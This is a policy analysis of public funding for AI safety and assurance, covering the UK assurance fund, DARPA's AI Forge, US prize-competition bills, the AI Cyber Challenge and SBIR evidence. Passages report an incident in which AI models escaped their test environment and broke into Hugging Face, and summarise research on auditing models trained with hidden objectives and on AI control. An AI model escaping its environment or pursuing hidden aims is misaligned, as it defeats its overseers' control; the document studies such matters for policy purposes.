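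Few of the 524 firms are independent auditors of the kind the roadmap is about. The largest group is AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that use AI and check it in-house. The 84 specialists accounted for only £0.36 billion of the total.

If the market kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, about 18% a year, it would reach £6.53 billion in 2035. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, the minister's statement to Parliament, gave £18.8 billion as the most it might be worth that year if the barriers to widespread AI adoption disappeared. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year, and the roadmap doesn't explain how it was calculated. The condition concerns how much AI British companies will use and has little to do with how well anybody checks it.

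Even an accurate forecast of sales would be a poor guide to safety. Suppose hospitals buy 100 quick audits at 30 each, so the market is worth 3,000. A new public tool then cuts the cost of a thorough audit from 70 to 10 for any auditor, and competition brings the price down to 15. The hospitals now buy 100 thorough audits for 1,500, so the market has halved although every hospital is safer. A law that required useless paperwork would expand the market without making hospitals safer.

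A government that wanted to measure safety could plant known faults in a set of AI systems, ask auditors to examine the systems and publish how many faults each auditor found. It could also compare accident rates in audited and unaudited systems. Either would be harder than counting firms, but the results would help buyers as well as ministers.

### Where the £11 million goes

The fund is meant to support research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). DSIT told Parliament that the fund would concentrate on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include financial services, life sciences and defence. The government selected those sectors for their growth prospects. If it had chosen the fund's sectors by risk alone, it might have added policing or welfare, where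 people harmed by a faulty system can't switch to another provider.

Applications were due to open in spring 2026. In late September techUK, a trade association for technology companies, was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". By early October the department had apparently not announced any grants to companies or any evaluation, or published rules on who may apply, what share of the cost it will pay or who will own the results.

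Most of the £11 million fund may already be committed. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a payment of £10.5 million before tax to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to run a new centre until March 2030. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that it forms part of the £11 million. If the fund covers the full pre-tax amount, £500,000 is left for everyone else, about what the department gave four teams in an earlier competition for ways to audit AI for bias. But the contract costs £12.6 million with tax, more than the entire fund, so some of the money may come from another budget.

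Assurance companies hoping for grants may be disappointed, but the centre addresses the market failure better than many small product grants would. Any auditor can use a reliable method for measuring how an AI system behaves, and hospitals can use the same method to judge auditors.

The department awarded the contract without competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative. That is plausible for measurement standards, but less obviously true of helping industry to develop new assurance products, another part of the contract, which a university or a research company could also do. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, guests at the opening on 10 November will hear about future funding, so some of the money may still reach companies through the centre.

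The centre's published targets are easy to meet. They require at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. Three papers a year that no auditor reads would meet the research target. A better target would be the number of auditors using the centre's methods, or how much more often auditors find planted faults when they use those methods.

The department could borrow the missing grant rules from another of its schemes. DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) normally pays up to half of a commercial project's eligible costs. It will consider up to 70% if the project would not go ahead for less, the applicant asks for the minimum necessary, and others get broad access to the result. The first two conditions come close to tests of additionality and minimum subsidy. Access matters especially for assurance, because a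 hospital can't judge an audit that relies on a secret test. A company could keep ownership of its software and still publish how the test works and how often it fails.

### Who pays the auditor

In the example, the hospital bought the audit. Often the developer hires the auditor instead and shows the report to its customers. Even a developer that can tell a thorough audit from a quick one may prefer the quick one, as long as customers accept both. DSIT found that most buyers of assurance were mainly trying to protect their reputation, and a lenient report does that well until something goes wrong. An auditor that wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient.

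Members of the public seem aware of part of the danger. In focus groups with 35 people, participants said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from developers with a profit motive. One wanted a trusted body, "not the makers of this stuff". An outside auditor only partly meets that demand if the makers choose the auditor and can dismiss it.

The main safeguard being prepared is the code of ethics. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, welcomed the attention to auditors' independence and suggested that existing assurance standards could apply to AI, perhaps with additions. A voluntary code doesn't bind auditors who decline to sign it. Accreditation would go further, since the accreditor checks that firms are impartial. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory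 group, represents companies that build and use AI. These companies know what auditors need to see, but they also have an interest in undemanding rules.

Changing who chooses the auditor would probably do more. Esther Duflo and other economists tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory there picked and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

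The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that the central pool alone would be enough. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than measurements of an AI system, which is another reason to fund measurement research. Insurers and investors could add some pressure, because they lose money when an auditor misses a serious fault. techUK reports that they have begun to ask for evidence of assurance. A central pool would cost taxpayers little beyond its administration, since developers would still pay for the audits.

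## AI Forge: an American research forum shared with AI companies

Two US federal agencies have brought AI companies into publicly funded safety research at an early stage, when the problems to study are being chosen. The agencies are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university research in most fields outside medicine. Their programme, AI Forge, pays university teams to work for up to a year on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced on 1 June that a forum of universities, companies and government bodies guides the projects, and that a nonprofit administers the forum.

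They work with a testing and standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) announced that the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late 2026 it was called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change probably follows from a presidential order telling agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, but is a separate body with no part in AI Forge.

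### No payoff now, investment later

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that industry neglects research problems that "lack immediate commercial payoff". Its guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, traces these problems to the needs of soldiers and intelligence officers, who require AI that works in life-or-death situations, acts faster than people can supervise it and still passes strict certification. But DARPA also promised to create "viable pathways" for AI companies to invest in the same research. Rival companies can share such precompetitive research because it comes before the products on which they compete. DARPA offers as a hypothesis what NSF calls a principle, that this sharing will speed the adoption of AI by industry and government.

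The two claims are compatible if the uncertainty comes early and the profit late, even though a company that expects to profit from a result has a reason to pay for it. Suppose a first trial of some method costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of success. If it succeeds, a company can spend 10 on developing the method and earn 16, a gain of 6. The trial is worth only a fifth of 6, or 1.2, to the company, so the company won't pay 2 for it. If the state pays and the trial succeeds, the company will spend the 10 without further help. The trial is also a good use of public money if success would bring other people benefits of 20, because the expected gain to everyone is then a fifth of 26, or 5.2, which is more than the trial costs.

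If the chance of success were one in two, the trial would be worth 3 to the company, enough to justify paying for it. But a company that expects DARPA to fund the trial would do better to wait, because it would then get the same value without paying. Putting a problem on a public list can therefore delay private research on it, especially when companies helped to write the list.

The first list had 15 challenges in three areas: AI interpretability, AI control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). The table's classification of five of these challenges is a rough judgement, not DARPA's own.

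| Topic | Who has a reason to pay now | Do DARPA's two claims fit together? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a failure without seeing inside the model | Users and investigators, more than developers | The lack of payoff is plausible, later investment less so |
| Resisting corrupted training data | Every developer, though rivals could copy the method | Yes |
| Common tests of resistance to attack | Buyers as a group | Yes |
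| Checking scientific results produced by AI | Companies that sell AI for research | The lack of payoff is doubtful |
| Protecting systems that keep learning while in use | Companies that want to sell such systems | Yes, but with a capability spillover |

Tracing failures from the outside is an especially good use of public money, although companies may never take over this work. DARPA wants methods that let an operator establish what went wrong and who was responsible. A developer can already examine its own model and may not welcome better evidence that it caused an accident.

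Checking scientific results is closer to ordinary product development. A laboratory won't pay much for an AI system whose findings it can't trust, so the seller has a reason to make those findings checkable. The public might still pay for a neutral method, because customers would trust a test more if the seller didn't design it.

DARPA maintains that the military benefits of continuously learning systems outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to deal with the security problems. If they succeed, companies could sell a more capable product sooner. The military may want that, but a safety funder would have to subtract any added danger from the benefits.

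The Hugging Face break-in in July weakened the claim about AI control. A developer that can lose weeks of training after such an incident has an immediate commercial reason to study control. Methods that outsiders can verify and every developer can use may still need public money.

### How the forum chooses projects

DARPA drew up the first list after a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and the participants agreed on the problems. The guide doesn't name the companies.

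The nonprofit Riverside Research sends out the call for proposals and collects the responses, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the software company that runs the forum's website. Each university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then selects the winners. Riverside Research negotiates their contracts, and after 12 months the winning teams demonstrate their results to the Council.

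The agencies revise the list every six months. For the second round, they cut it from 15 challenges to nine and added a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Frequent revision makes sense in a field where a problem can become obsolete within a year. But the list will change at least once during a 12-month project, and a doctoral student needs several years to finish a thesis. A university that hires people for one challenge can't be sure the next list will still include it. The programme therefore suits quick trials of risky ideas, like the one in the example, better than long-term basic research.

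DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request for information. They are weak evidence of the urgent national demand that DARPA took them to prove, because a response took at most eight pages and was not binding. They do show that many universities will accept the terms, which are unusually strict about intellectual property.

### Who pays, and who may use the results

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The forum limited first-round projects to $1.5 million each, including salaries and overheads. A Department of War announcement listed AI Forge at $40 million, under an agreement between the department (formerly the Department of Defense) and NSF. The version published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, doesn't give the period the money covers or each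 agency's share. If all of it went to projects at the first-round limit, the $40 million would fund about 26 projects.

Projects receive computing in addition to their main grant. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing and model use they need, with no fixed ceiling per project, and GovSignals tells them to leave the cost out of their main budget. Keeping this cost separate is sensible for universities, because experiments on the strongest models could otherwise consume most of a grant. But the forum hasn't published who pays for the computing. If AI companies provide access for free, they are making a real contribution, though it costs them less than the list price. If the government buys the access from them, the programme is also a customer of the companies that helped choose its topics.

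The published terms mention no cash payment from companies. Universities pay for their own travel to the pitch day and may have to contribute more. When applicants asked whether they must share a project's cost, the forum referred them to the award criteria in its solicitation. Federal policy is moving toward cost-sharing. The administration's new science strategy requires grant recipients to share costs with private funders or with state and local governments, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, NSF's acting head, Stone (2026), promised to use industry cost-sharing "where appropriate" in programmes that turn discoveries into applications. If AI Forge required matching money, it would matter a great deal whether it came from a university's own funds or from an AI company that wanted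 the result.

DARPA told universities in June that forum members would share the intellectual property from the projects, preferably under an open-source licence, and that any university unwilling to share should not respond. Sharing results only among members gives companies a reason to join, but excludes non-members, such as a hospital or a small developer. An open licence lets anybody use the results, including companies that contributed nothing.

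The first round favoured openness. The forum expects permissive licences and encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anybody use, change and sell the software and also covers the contributors' patents. Teams must disclose any older inventions their work relies on, because free software is of little use if it needs a component that somebody else controls. These terms make it easy for companies to adopt the results, but they also let a company build a result into a secret product without paying anything back or publishing its improvements, so the public doesn't get the share of the profit that Mazzucato wants.

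### What SEMATECH did to private research

DARPA has shared research with an industry before. In 1987, when American chip makers were losing market share to Japanese ones, 14 of them formed a consortium, SEMATECH, to improve their manufacturing. The government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members together contributed about as much. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

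In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending relative to sales at member and other American chip companies, before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that membership reduced members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

One reading is that the members stopped duplicating each other's work. Suppose three companies would each spend 10 on the same study. If they commission it jointly for 12, private spending falls by 18 and all three still get the results. The other reading is that public money crowded out some of the members' own spending.

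The size of the fall favours the first reading. The government paid about $100 million a year, so even if every public dollar had replaced a private one, that would explain only a third of the estimated fall. Irwin and Klenow also thought their result was consistent with members sharing research. But the study measured spending, not discoveries, so members may simply have done less research. The companies also chose whether to join, and something else about them may have changed at the same time.

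Neither reading makes a good case for the subsidy. If sharing saves the three companies 18, they have a strong reason to share without help. SEMATECH's history supports this, since its members kept it going after federal funding ended in 1996. Public money may still have been needed at the start, to get rivals to cooperate when each would have preferred to let the others pay. That would justify a subsidy with an end date.

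Unlike SEMATECH, AI Forge has universities do the research and charges companies no published fee. The government could infer something about the private return from SEMATECH's fee, because a group of companies that willingly pays half the cost of a programme presumably expects to get at least that much out of it. Without a fee, officials have only the companies' word that the research has no payoff for them.

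Public funding could still crowd out private research. A company might close its own interpretability project once a university offers similar results for free, and nobody outside the company would notice. DARPA could ask each participating company to report confidentially what it spends on each listed topic, and then check whether that spending falls.

SEMATECH's members were also reluctant to reveal their best manufacturing processes, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment that all of them bought from outside suppliers. AI companies will likewise probably share tests and records of attacks more readily than their training methods, which is another reason to expect AI Forge to do best with common measurements.

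### National security as a reason to pay

Defence is a textbook public good, so a government that funds safety research for its armed forces doesn't need to show that the whole world will contribute. Money for defence is also easier to find. The Atlantic Council noted that the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF by more than half. A partner in the Department of War may protect research that a civilian agency could no longer afford.

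But the government is the customer as well as the funder, and the research lacks a commercial payoff partly because of what the government has chosen to demand. The Department of War named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as future suppliers of AI resources for its classified networks. If it refused to buy any system whose decisions its staff couldn't audit, these companies would have an immediate commercial reason to do the research. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the president had already made reliable and controllable systems an aim of his policy on AI in national security.

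Government purchasing can't replace all of the grants. No supplier can promise a method that nobody has invented, and a contract with one company may leave its rivals without the knowledge. The government could reasonably fund the early research and publish the results, then require their use in its contracts and leave suppliers to pay for the rest.

Critics can fairly object that a military agenda is narrow. The challenges concern operators, missions and adversaries, and give little attention to people who are refused a loan by a faulty system or find fake intimate images of themselves online. Project leaders must also be American citizens or permanent residents, so many researchers at American universities cannot lead a team. Supporters can reply that much of the knowledge is general. A method that finds the cause of a failure in a military planning system may also work in a hospital, and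 the open licences allow the hospital to use it. This reply is convincing for interpretability and common tests, but less so for problems that arise from military secrecy or combat.

Faster adoption may also undo some of the safety gain. If research halves the number of accidents per use and the armed forces then use AI three times as often, the total number of accidents rises by half. More use brings benefits too, but DARPA can't count adoption as evidence of safety.

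### Companies that help to set the agenda

Companies can influence AI Forge without giving it money, whereas the worry about the Alignment Project concerned its donors. Companies helped choose the challenges, and DARPA warned universities that company representatives might see their June submissions after joining the forum. DARPA also offers companies national security credibility, access to university talent and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A company that helps design the tests for its own products could steer those tests towards what it already does well.

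One argument for the arrangement is that the companies know where their methods fail, while a university team working alone might spend a year on a problem the companies have already solved. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme for DARPA, argued that the research needs both the companies' scale and the universities' depth. The workshop's outcome is also mildly reassuring. Tools for assigning responsibility after a failure made the first list, and a challenge on "causal accountability" appears on the second, so the companies evidently didn't keep the subject out.

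The first list had a separate challenge for common tests of resistance to attack, but the second did not. The tests may now be part of another challenge, and there is no evidence that a company asked for the change. But outsiders can't tell what happened, because the forum's public pages don't include the reasons for dropping a topic, the names of the companies taking part or the members of the Governing Council. Publishing all three would cost almost nothing. Companies could then advise on the problems, and people without a stake in the results could choose the winners.

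Some of the companies could also easily afford a membership fee. If eight companies split half of the $40 million equally, each would pay $2.5 million. SEMATECH's members likewise covered half of its budget. But companies that pay will expect more say over the topics. A fee based on revenue, paid into a common pool and carrying no vote, would reduce that problem, though companies might then not join.

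### The first round

The first round had closed to applicants by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. Around then, the forum's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The programme was less than three months old, so contracts may have been under negotiation. The forum then issued its second list and promised a new schedule for 23 October, but neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have named a winning project by late 2026.

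DARPA intends to judge the programme partly by whether it creates a lasting partnership between government, universities and companies. That is a poor measure, because a partnership can last for years on public money without making any system safer. The programme's promise of "viable pathways" suggests a better measure. Two years after a project ends, DARPA could check whether any company is spending its own money on the method the project produced, and whether anyone other than the inventors has used it to find a fault.

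## Prize competitions for safety research

AI Forge pays university teams before anyone knows whether their methods will work. In December 2025, US senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed paying for research on similar problems only after it succeeds. Their bill, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, would require the Department of Homeland Security to run at least one prize competition each in interpretability and adversarial robustness.

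### What the bill would pay for

The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, a quarter of the sum listed for AI Forge. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The department would have 270 days from enactment to start both competitions.

The competitions' aims are partly commercial. The interpretability research must be relevant to AI products that are on sale or in wide use, and the robustness competition is for "capable" models that can resist attack in at least one high-risk use in government or industry. The press release *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against adversaries such as China. It also quotes Banks on understanding changes in the labour market, which the bill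 doesn't address.

The bill doesn't specify the size of the prizes, who may win them, or who will own the results. For most of this, it relies on a general law about federal prizes, the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*.

- A company can win cash only if it is incorporated in the United States and has its main place of business there. Individuals must be citizens or permanent residents.
- Winners keep what they invent. The government gains no rights without their written consent, though it may negotiate a licence.
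- Judges may come from private companies, but they can't work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one.
- Companies and charities may add to the prize money, and the department may not favour them in return.

The rule on judges is clearer than anything the Alignment Project has published about conflicts of interest, but the ownership rule is weaker than the Alignment Project's because a winner could take public money for a safety method and then keep the method secret.

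On 1 September 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's homeland security committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, listed no activity there. Representative August Pfluger introduced a House version later that month, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

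### The argument from the Hugging Face breach

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the bill, used the July break-in at Hugging Face to argue for it in August 2026. In ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow points out that OpenAI never told its models to leave their test environment. Their behaviour came from training, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. Dorshow argues that interpretability still explains only parts of what a model does, and that no defence reliably withstands attack. He expects companies to neglect this research because they compete on capability and its returns are uncertain. He argues that Congress should fund it because charities have too little money to make up the difference.

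The breach is good evidence that some necessary knowledge is missing, but weaker evidence that companies won't pay for it, because the breach harmed OpenAI too. Dorshow also treats the difficulty of the research as a reason for public funding, but difficulty alone is not a market failure, since hard problems are expensive for the state too.

The proposed competitions also only partly fit the incident. Adversarial robustness concerns attacks on a model, and at Hugging Face the models were the attackers. Interpretability might have helped people anticipate the models' behaviour or explain it afterwards. Dorshow says that alignment research could prevent models from taking unwanted actions, but neither competition is for alignment. His historical examples, the National Institutes of Health and the Human Genome Project, mostly involved paying researchers in advance, so they support public funding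 in general but offer little evidence for prizes. He calls the bill a first step.

Some senators drew other lessons from the breach. At a 30 September hearing of a subcommittee of the committee that has the bill, Josh Hawley said AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked for more public disclosure of capabilities and incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports no agreement on what to do next. Liability could also lower the cost of the prizes, just as it can lower the minimum subsidy.

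### When a team will enter

A prize sponsor sets a goal and pays whoever reaches it, whereas a grant funder pays first and has to guess which team will succeed. Prize entrants bear the cost, and they need to know what counts as success.

Suppose a team would have to spend 2 (in millions of dollars) and has a one-in-four chance of winning. If its work has no other value, the prize must be at least 8, because a quarter of 8 is 2. But if the team expects to earn 1 from its software whether or not it wins, a prize of 4 is enough. If it expects to earn 2, it will build the software without any prize. In general,

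prize needed = max(0, C − P) / q

where C is the team's cost, P is its private return and q is its chance of winning. The top of the fraction is the minimum subsidy. At the same one-in-four chance, project B would need a prize of 12 and project A one of 36.

A prize isn't necessarily cheaper than grants. If four teams each have a one-in-four chance of winning a prize of 8 and no private return, the state could instead give each team a grant of 2, which also costs 8 in total. The advantage of a prize is that teams use their own knowledge of their prospects to decide whether to try. The state also keeps its money if the prize is for meeting a fixed standard and nobody meets it.

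The sponsor still has to guess the private return when it sets the prize. If it offers 8 when 4 would have been enough, more teams will enter, until eight teams each have a one-in-eight chance of winning. The extra money then pays for four more attempts, which are wasted unless the teams try different ideas.

Paying afterwards has two other drawbacks. Few university teams can spend 2 with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing back. The bill also doesn't stop companies from entering work they had already done for their own reasons, so a large AI developer with its own interpretability researchers could win public money for a result it already had. The department could avoid paying for such results by letting large developers compete only for recognition.

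### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has tested prizes in a neighbouring field, cybersecurity. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on such software. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the scoring rewarded teams for finding a flaw, proving that it was real and repairing it, with credit for speed and accuracy. The systems had to work without human help.

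DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). Another $1.4 million was available for using the systems in critical infrastructure. Together these prizes total $23.9 million, more than twice what the Senate bill would authorise for two competitions.

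Well over half of that money was awarded for reaching the final, so each finalist had $2 million towards the cost of the second year. DARPA in effect combined a prize with a grant, and chose the grant recipients by a practical test instead of written proposals. This deals with much of the problem that some teams can't afford to compete and lose.

The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final. The systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, although this evidently excludes the years of development.

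These results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the improvement the prize caused. Some of it presumably came from better language models that AI companies released during the year and would have built without the prize. There was also no comparison group of similar teams funded by grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found limited information on whether federal prizes work in general.

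The teams also had commercial prospects. The three winners told CyberScoop that they would put most of the prize money into further research or look for ways to commercialise their systems. AI companies reduced the cost of taking part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final, a combined $150,000 per team. In the example above, a gift of that size would lower the prize needed from 8 to 7.4. The companies got a public demonstration that their models can repair software.

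DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. The requirement lets the public benefit even from the work it funded by teams that lost. But it also lets rivals copy the systems, so teams earn less from them and need a larger prize. Attackers can also use the released systems to look for flaws, though DARPA expects defenders to gain more.

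The Department of Homeland Security could probably make open release a condition of entry, but the Senate bill doesn't require it to. The general prize law might also keep out some strong teams. The winner, Team Atlanta, brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, and a team like that might have trouble meeting the law's rules on companies and citizenship.

### Can interpretability have a finish line?

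DARPA could score the systems because its organisers knew where they had planted the flaws. Usually nobody knows the true explanation of an AI model's behaviour, so judges have nothing to compare an entrant's explanation with.

Organisers could also set problems whose answers they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could see only the model's answers, not its internal numbers or training data. A prize could use the same design with many models and hidden aims. But the successful teams found some of their best clues by searching the training data, so a competition meant to advance interpretability would have to withhold that data.

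The bill's definition of interpretability, which includes how well people understand how a model's output changes with its input, suggests another test. Organisers could show an entrant's explanation to a group of people, ask them to predict the model's answers to new questions, and compare their predictions with those of a group that hadn't seen the explanation. Entrants might do well at this by studying the model's answers without looking inside it, so the questions would have to include cases where past answers give no clue, such as a model that behaves differently after a secret trigger word.

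The bill requires neither kind of test. Instead, the department must consider how broadly a submission's principles apply, its practical value in high-risk uses, and how likely it is to lead to standards. A sensible panel can judge these things, and finished work is easier to judge than a proposal. But a team that can't predict how the judges will decide can't estimate its chance of winning, so it may need a larger prize to take part. A competing bill, described in *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* from Senator Cory Booker's office, is stricter. The National Science Foundation would have to publish targets, measures of success and methods of checking them for each competition, with prizes of at least $1 million. Explainability is one of the bill's topics, although most of it is about using AI to solve problems in other fields. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run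 prizes for using AI* reported that an earlier version failed in 2024.

When a competition has a precise score, entrants will work on the score and neglect whatever it leaves out. Suppose one method finds 90% of planted aims but only 20% of those that arise in ordinary training, while another finds 60% of both. A competition that tested only planted aims would reward the first method, even though the second is more useful in practice. The AI Cyber Challenge gives a small hint of this problem. Its systems did about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java, but they repaired 11 of 12 real flaws in Java and none of six in C. Six cases are too few to prove much, but a sponsor should give credit for finding real problems as well as planted ones.

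In a robustness competition, the easiest way for a model to resist every attack is to refuse every request. The bill's requirement that models be capable guards against this, but it may also reward general capability, as many safety benchmarks do. The bill's provision for a red-teaming phase with a separate group of contestants is a better safeguard. If that group wins money for every successful attack, the builders can't prepare for a fixed list of tests. Robustness therefore suits prizes better than interpretability does. An interpretability prize could reward detecting planted aims, but grants would still have to support the search for general principles.

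An advance purchase commitment pays a developer only if its product both works and gets used. The economist Michael Kremer proposed it in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2000) for diseases of poor countries, whose people can't pay enough to attract drug companies. Donors promise to buy a set quantity, at a set price, of any vaccine that meets a standard. Countries that want the vaccine contribute a little, so a vaccine that meets the standard but that no country wants earns nothing. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for a pneumococcal vaccine, though companies had already developed such vaccines to a late stage. A government could likewise promise to pay half the price of the first 500 audits done with any tool that finds nine in ten planted faults. Kremer's safeguard would be weaker here, because a hospital can't easily tell whether an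 audit was good. There must also be a product to buy, so the promise could support a testing tool like project B but not a study like project A.

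## American small-business research grants and what they achieved

No AI safety fund has run long enough to show how much research it caused. The best evidence on that question comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), an American programme that dates from 1982. Federal agencies use it to pay small firms for research that should serve a public mission and also lead to something the firms can sell, from medical devices to aircraft parts. Economists have probably studied SBIR more closely than any other programme with both public and commercial aims.

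### How the grants work

A federal agency that spends $100 million or more a year on research outside its own laboratories must reserve 3.2% of that money for the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Eleven agencies currently do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A smaller related programme pays firms to work with universities and other research institutions. *Small Business Research Programs*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the two programmes' awards at $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2024.

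The Small Business Administration (SBA) writes the common rules. SBA's *Policy Directives* divides a project into three phases.

1. In Phase I, the firm finds out whether its idea is technically feasible.
2. In Phase II, it develops the idea further, usually into a prototype.
3. In Phase III, it sells the result or continues the work with private money, or with federal money from outside the programme.

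Cohen et al. (2026), three researchers who took part in official reviews of SBIR, give the limits as $305,000 for a Phase I award and $2 million for Phase II. Agencies can offer less. NASA, for example, raised its maximums to $225,000 for Phase I and $1.275 million for Phase II in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026), and accepts only firms with up to 500 employees.

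During a protection period, the government may use a firm's software internally but generally can't release it to outsiders without the firm's permission. This helps the firm earn money from its product, but a safety test developed on these terms could stay secret.

SBIR's legal authority lapsed on 1 October 2025. A law restored it on 13 April 2026 and extended it until 30 September 2031.

### Just above and just below the line

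The SBA's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026) reports more than $81 billion in awards since 1982 and lists the chip company Qualcomm as an early recipient. Such successes are weak evidence that the awards worked, because agencies try to pick promising firms, some of which would have succeeded without help.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the Energy Department's records to get round this problem. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the available money determined how many received grants. Suppose the budget covers three grants. The third and fourth firms are probably about equally promising, but only the third gets a grant. If firms just above the cutoff do better than firms just below it over many competitions, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The records, which Howell (2019)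 also analysed in a report for the department, cover applications from 1995 to 2013 in energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil fuels.

A Phase I grant, then worth up to $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), put the chance at 10% without a grant and 19% with one. Revenue rose too. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported that the grant also increased a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, by at least 30%.

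Out of 100 winners near the funding cutoff, about 19 raised venture capital, and about ten of those would have done so without the grant. An agency that took credit for all 19 would claim about twice its real effect. At $150,000 each, the 100 grants cost $15 million, or about $1.7 million for each of the nine extra firms that raised venture capital.

Whether these Energy Department awards were worth the money depends partly on how much others gained. Cohen et al. report that for every patent from a firm with one of the awards, spillovers led other firms and inventors to produce three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States.

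In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell concludes that the early grants did not on average crowd out private capital. She argues that the money helped by paying for prototypes, which let firms show that their technology worked. She thinks it unlikely that the grants helped mainly because investors took an award as a sign that a firm was good. The effects were larger for firms short of cash.

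The design measures a grant's effect only on firms near the funding cutoff. Firms at the top of the list may have had other offers, so the result is a better guide to adding a few grants than to abolishing the programme.

### Why the bigger grants did less

Phase II grants of up to $1 million had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Part of the explanation is adverse selection: the firms that applied were weaker on average than those that did not. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for a Phase II grant, and these were disproportionately firms that had already raised venture capital.

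This weakens the case for large follow-up grants, though it doesn't prove that $1 million is useless to every firm, since those with the best use for it may have got it from investors. One Phase II grant cost as much as six or seven Phase I grants. If the next-ranked firms had responded like those near the cutoff, that many Phase I grants would have led to about 0.6 more firms raising venture capital, on average.

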